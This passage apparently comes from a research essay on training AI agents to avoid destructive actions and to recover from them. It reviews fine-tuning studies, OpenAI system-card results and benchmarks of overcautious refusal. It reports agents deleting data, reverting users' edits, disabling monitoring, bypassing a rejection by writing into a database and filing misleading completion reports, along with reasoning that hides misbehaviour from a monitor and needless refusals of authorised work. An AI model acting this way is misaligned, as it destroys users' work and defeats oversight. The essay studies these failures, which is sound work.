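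OpenAI also simulated Astra's work on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misalignment than Sol, but it still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval.

This is good evidence that newer agents behave better partway through a job, so the older results are a poor guide to current failure rates. But the figures compare two models, not early and late steps of one model's runs, so they don't show whether Astra becomes less likely to recover as a run goes on. The two obstacle tests, like the earlier experiments with denied calls, also give the agent a clear signal that something is wrong, which "Table dropped" does not.

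## Can recovery be trained on agent transcripts directly?

If training on text does not help enough at step 7, developers can train the model on agent transcripts that include tool calls and their results. Developers mostly use this kind of training to help agents finish more tasks, and it can make the agents less safe.

### Ordinary agent training can weaken refusal

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five safety-trained models on harmless demonstrations of agents browsing the web or writing and running code, then gave each model harmful tasks.

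| Model and type of work | Harmful tasks completed: before | After | Harmful tasks refused: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 24% | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 27% | 54% | 3% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 14% | 57% | 3% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 43% | 66% | 15% | 3% |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 63% | 72% | 14% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 58% | 86% | 6% | 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 30% | 42% | 40% | 37% |
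| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50% | 78% | 20% | 3% |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after training, but some of the increase came from greater skill rather than fewer refusals. Qwen completed four times as many harmful web tasks even though it refused more of them, so it must have become better at browsing. Refusal rates are therefore better evidence of lost safety. They fell in all five coding tests, though only slightly for GPT-4o-mini, and in one of the three web tests.

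The loss seems to happen in the first few tokens, where Qi and colleagues found that safety training has most of its effect. Before the extra training, every refusal Llama gave in the web test began with "I cannot". Afterwards, the model gave high probability to first tokens that begin the task. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found that training on harmless data also erodes recovery, so a model that is taught recovery on text and then tool use may neither refuse nor recover.

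Hahm and colleagues tried to restore refusals with a prefill. Starting every response with "I can't" made the Llama agent refuse all the harmful web tasks, but it also cut the agent's success on harmless web tasks from 22% to 10% and on harmless coding tasks from 84% to 47%. They then automated the search for a better opening, using a language model to propose five candidates in each of 20 rounds. They scored each candidate by adding the agent's success rate on harmless tasks to its refusal rate on harmful ones. The highest-scoring openings raised refusals by an average of 68 percentage points in web tasks and 45 in coding tasks, while success on harmless tasks fell by only about 2 points.

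The Llama web agent refused 79% of harmful tasks when the added text opened its response, but only 14% when similarly optimised text came at the end of the user's prompt. This difference is another sign that the start of a turn is a good place to intervene, and an agent starts a new turn at step 7. But the search favoured openings that make a model refuse harmful requests, and the shop owner's request was harmless. The method also leaves the weights (the model's learned parameters) unchanged, so the agent loses the protection whenever the harness omits the prefix.

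### Teaching agents which tasks to refuse

Other researchers have included safety examples in agent training. *AgentAlign* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) treats safety as a single choice between executing an instruction and refusing it, given a set of tools.

1. They listed 42 general abilities, such as searching the web or managing files.
2. A language model combined these into sequences of one to five actions that a wrongdoer might follow. After manual review, 240 sequences remained.
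3. They wrote several simulated tools for each ability. A sequence of N actions with M tools for each action has Mᴺ concrete versions, so three actions with four tools each give 64.
4. A language model wrote harmful instructions for some of these versions, and harmless instructions that use the same sequences. Some of the harmless ones involve sensitive work, such as security testing.
5. After automatic checks, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote refusals to the harmful instructions, and Mistral Large carried out the harmless ones in the simulated environment.

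The data set has 18,749 examples, including 4,010 from two public collections. The researchers trained three small models on it and tested them on AgentHarm, which pairs 176 harmful tasks with 176 harmless ones.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused: before | After | Harmless tasks refused: before | After | Score on harmless tasks: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0.0% | 79.5% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 69.1% | 63.3% |
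| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.6% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 5.7% | 53.4% | 64.2% |
| Functionary-Small | 52.8% | 88.6% | 0.6% | 12.5% | 45.9% | 53.5% |

These are large gains. By comparison, an instruction to refuse harmful requests raised Ministral's refusal rate only from 0.0% to 0.6%. Training on agent tasks can clearly change which tasks an agent accepts.

Training on agent transcripts may do little for an agent that has already started a harmful task. In the new data, harmful instructions lead to refusals and harmless ones to completed work, so a transcript with tool calls is nearly always one that the model should continue. Qi and colleagues described the same gap in text data, which lacks examples that start badly and then stop. The test scores are consistent with this. On the harmful tasks that the trained models did not refuse, they still earned 47% to 51% of the available points, compared with 46% to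 67% before training. However, AgentHarm counts a late refusal as a refusal, so the refusal rates can't show separately whether the models got better at stopping partway.

### Leaving the user's work alone

OpenAI has published the longest series of results on training agents not to destroy data. The training had begun by November 2025, when the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reported that OpenAI's coding agents were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during a task.

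Suppose an agent is rewriting a shop's checkout page while the owner corrects the tax rate in the same file. The agent finds a change it did not make, mistakes it for an error and restores its own version, which deletes the correction. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train against this. A second model played the user and made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and the agent earned a reward if it did not revert them.

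OpenAI also created a test of whether agents preserve the user's changes, where a perfect score is 1.00. With GPT-5.5 it added a harder test in which, after a long run, an agent has to undo its own changes without touching the user's. The table combines results from several system cards.

| Model | Relevant change that OpenAI describes | Avoids destructive actions | Reverts its own work perfectly | Preserves the user's work while reverting |
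|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | – | 0.66 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | – | 0.70 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Training with a simulated user | 0.75 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | The same training | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | The same training, and extra instructions in the product | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | – | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | Training to revert its own work | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
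| GPT-5.6 Sol | Training to avoid overwriting without extra cautious instructions | 0.83 | – | – |

The scores rose considerably over the first seven models, but training with a simulated user may account for little of the increase. The first model with this training scored 0.05 higher than its predecessor, which had gained 0.04 without it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes the same training for the next model, which gained only 0.01.

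The biggest jump, from 0.76 to 0.88, came with GPT-5.3-Codex. For that model, OpenAI also added instructions to its command-line product for the agent to resolve conflicting edits with the user before continuing. OpenAI later explained that it had tested and deployed earlier models with such cautious prompting, and had trained GPT-5.6 to do without it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83, against 0.88 for GPT-5.5 in the same comparison. Part of the earlier improvement may therefore have come from the instructions rather than the weights. It is hard to say how much, because each model differs from the last in many other ways and OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a copy that lacked the simulated user.

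### Undoing its own work

GPT-5.5 is the closest published example of training an agent to repair its mistakes. OpenAI wanted agents to distinguish their own work from the user's, protect the user's changes by default and "recover from mistakes". The share of perfect reversions rose from 0.18 for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 0.52 for GPT-5.5.

The last two columns of the table suggest that the training made the model much better at removing its own changes but barely better at preserving the user's work. If a perfect reversion has to leave the user's work intact, as the name implies, then GPT-5.4 cleaned up fully in 0.18 / 0.53 = 34% of the runs in which it preserved that work, and GPT-5.5 did so in 0.52 / 0.57 = 91%. The share of runs that preserved the user's work rose only from 53% to 57%. GPT-5.5 still damaged that work in 43% of these deliberately difficult runs, so an attempt at repair could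 easily have lost some of it.

Training an agent to avoid harmful actions apparently doesn't teach it to recover from them. GPT-5.3-Codex had nearly the best score for avoiding destructive actions but the worst for reverting its own, at 0.01. Among Hagverdiyev's small models, the one that did worst after a denied call had likewise rarely chosen a forbidden call to begin with.

OpenAI's examples of the work are reverting files and cleaning up, so the agent has probably been told to undo something. At step 7, nobody has asked the agent to undo anything, so it has to discover the loss itself. It also needs a source for the missing data. An agent can often work out from its transcript which lines it added to a file, but the rows of `orders_2025` were never in the transcript.

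The skill may only partly carry over to ordinary work. In OpenAI's resampling test, GPT-5.5 still treated existing work as its own more often than GPT-5.4 did.

### From GPT-5.6 to GPT-6

GPT-5.6 Sol did well on the narrow test of preserving edits, but OpenAI found that it took severe actions more often than GPT-5.5 in simulated internal coding work. OpenAI counts an action as severe (level 3 on its scale) if "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to" it. Examples include deleting cloud data without asking and disabling a monitoring system.

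OpenAI suspects that persistence was part of the cause. GPT-5.6 Sol kept trying for longer than GPT-5.5 at the highest reasoning settings, and system prompts that emphasised persistence could make the problem worse. If OpenAI is right, training an agent to be better at finishing hard jobs can work against training it to be careful.

GPT-6 Astra reversed the trend. OpenAI had both models continue the same 54,218 internal tasks, and its monitor flagged 73 severe cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for Astra. The drop is too large to be chance. If the flags are independent, the ratio is 34 / 73 = 0.47, and its 95% interval is

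exp(ln 0.47 ± 1.96 × √(1/34 + 1/73)) ≈ 0.31 to 0.70

which means that Astra took between 30% and 69% fewer severe actions. GPT-6 Sol, a smaller change from its predecessor of the same name, had 42 flags against 66 on 50,319 tasks. That is a reduction of 36%, with an interval from 6% to 57%.

The rates can be safely compared only within a single system card. Severe cases made up 0.01% of GPT-5.5's results in its own card and 0.135% of GPT-5.6 Sol's in the Astra card, but between the two cards OpenAI changed its severity levels and nearly doubled the number of categories it tracks.

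Two things could make Astra look better than it is. First, it seems to notice tests more often. Its reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags, so suspicion expressed in the reasoning does not explain the result. The second problem is harder to rule out. OpenAI's monitor relies on the model's reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. This matters less for deletions than for subtler faults, because a highly destructive command is usually visible in the transcript regardless of the reasoning.

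Even if the whole improvement is real, we can't credit it to any one kind of training. OpenAI changed several parts of Astra's training, from the choice of early training text to the grading in reinforcement learning, and the model is also more capable. A test with an unfamiliar temptation gives slightly better evidence that what Astra learned carried over between tasks. OpenAI gave the models extremely hard security exercises that included a forbidden shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI had penalised unauthorised actions in Astra's training but had not designed training tasks to imitate this test.

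Astra may also be better at telling users what happened. In coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol's final reports were misleading four times as often as Astra's. The misleading reports included false claims that work had been completed or checked. The published results don't show how often either model reported, without being asked, that it had destroyed something.

### The cost of stopping too often

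An agent that did nothing would never overwrite a user's edits, so OpenAI also reports how often a model both avoids overwriting and completes the task. This rate was 44% for GPT-5.5 and for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 avoided overwriting in 88% of its runs, which means it failed the task in half of those. Some of these failures are probably ordinary mistakes on difficult tasks.

Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTBOUNDARY*, set out to separate excessive caution from lack of skill. They wrote 2,787 families of tasks. Each family has four versions of one job, which use the same tools and need similar steps:

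- an ordinary, permitted version
- a version that looks risky but is authorised
- a version that looks routine but leads to something forbidden
- an openly harmful version.

The evaluation covered 17 combinations of model and harness on 1,000 task families. GPT-5.5 behaved safely on 99.5% of the routine-looking forbidden tasks but completed only 28.7% of the risky-looking authorised ones. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 99.9% and 40.4%. Caution seems to explain most of the failures to complete authorised tasks. An "uncensored" version of Qwen3.8-27B completed 90.2% of them, compared with 37.1% for the ordinary version, but it behaved safely on only 66.4% of the forbidden tasks, compared with 97.4%.

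Needless stops would matter even more for recovery, because most deletions are fine. Suppose one in 200 of an agent's deletions is a mistake, and the agent halts after 90% of its mistakes and 5% of the deletions the user wanted. In 10,000 deletions, it would halt after 45 of the 50 mistakes and about 498 of the 9,950 others. The user would see eleven needless halts for every useful one, and might reasonably switch the feature off. Flagging deletions is less disruptive, because a list of deleted tables in the final report takes seconds to read, while a halt can leave a job unfinished overnight.

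The researchers also trained a separate 14-billion-parameter model to reduce both kinds of error. It reads the agent's history and latest reasoning, and rewrites that reasoning if it is about to lead to a forbidden action or a needless refusal. The agent itself is unchanged and chooses its next action from the corrected reasoning.

| Agent | Authorised tasks completed: without | With | Safe on forbidden tasks: without | With |
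|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 57.8% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.6% | 58.9% | 91.2% | 95.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 45.0% | 63.0% | 82.2% | 97.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 68.4% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 60.7% | 97.4% | 98.8% |

Across ten configurations, completion of authorised tasks rose by an average of 18.2 percentage points and safety on forbidden tasks by 5.4. An untrained version of the component raised GPT-5.5's completion rate to 46.7% but lowered its safety to 87.6%. Training taught the component to recognise when the agent should proceed, instead of just encouraging it to. Even with the trained component, GPT-5.5's safety across all four versions of the tasks fell from 99.4% to 95.5%.

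This component was trained to correct an agent's decisions before a forbidden action, not after one, although rewriting the agent's reasoning just after it reads "Table dropped" would be a natural way to prompt recovery. The benchmark also gives no credit to an agent that takes a forbidden action and then stops.

### Can the weights hold action safety?

Li and Zhao argued that training can't make actions safe, because the limits of the user's permission lie outside the model. OpenAI takes nearly the opposite position. Its *Safety overview* (2026) calls the model's own alignment the "primary lever" for preventing misbehaviour and describes monitoring as an additional layer.

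The results so far contradict the strong form of Li and Zhao's claim, because *AgentAlign* changed what agents do by changing only their weights. The component from Yang and colleagues is mixed evidence. It works at run time because evidence about permission often appears only then, as Li and Zhao argue. But it is itself a trained model, and it learned to read such evidence in a way that worked with agents from several companies.

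OpenAI's simulated office work, described earlier, allows a rough comparison between training and a written rule, because OpenAI also ran its models with a policy in the prompt that told them when to ask for the user's approval. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of destructive actions fell to 0.0%, which the newer model, Astra, had reached without it. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of all harmful outcomes fell to 8.0%, still well above Astra's rate with or without the policy.

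Training worked less well when the instructions did not state the limit. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated security exercises that seemed to have internet access by accident. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets or took similar steps in 60 of 499 runs. When they excluded it more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, so the first figure may overstate what it would do in reality. The difference still fits Li and Zhao's account, because one clearer instruction removed nearly all the bad behaviour.

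Astra has also ignored limits it could see. In one simulated coding task, a user asked it to add fake accounts to a test workspace. When the normal route rejected the request, Astra wrote the accounts directly into the database. The transcript contained the rejection, so better training could in principle have prevented this. The same is true of step 7, where the transcript contains the description "used by refunds".

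### What a recovery example for an agent would contain

Researchers already have most of the parts they would need to train recovery after a destructive call. In place of a harmful opening, each example would start with a transcript T that ends with the result of the destructive call. A good continuation c would follow, and training would minimise

−log P(c | T)

In the disk-space example, the agent in c would leave `payments_2025` and the backups alone and tell the owner about `orders_2025`. As in the text methods, the destructive call appears only to the right of the bar, so the model would not learn to make it. Each example would need a matching one in which the deleted table was disposable and the agent correctly carries on. Otherwise, the agent could learn to halt after every deletion. The task families from Yang and colleagues show how to write matched pairs, and a simulator like OpenAI's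 could supply the tool results without deleting anything real.

Planted mistakes may not be enough, because models trained only by imitation in the text studies learned to abandon planted text but often finished their own. The agent would also have to practise on mistakes it makes itself. Equal rewards for a corrected mistake and for no mistake, as in the method from Sel, Keshava and colleagues, would give it no reason to check a table before dropping it. The rewards R would have to satisfy

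R(no damage) > R(damage, then a report) > R(damage, no report)

The first inequality gives the agent a reason to be careful, and the second gives it a reason to be honest afterwards. If reporting damage earned the same penalty as the damage alone, plus another for not finishing the job, the agent would do better by keeping quiet. The second inequality also depends on a grader that can find damage the agent hasn't mentioned. A grader that reads only the final report can't do this, because the agent would write "Disk usage is down to 60%" whether or not it had damaged anything. The grader needs to compare the database before and after the run.
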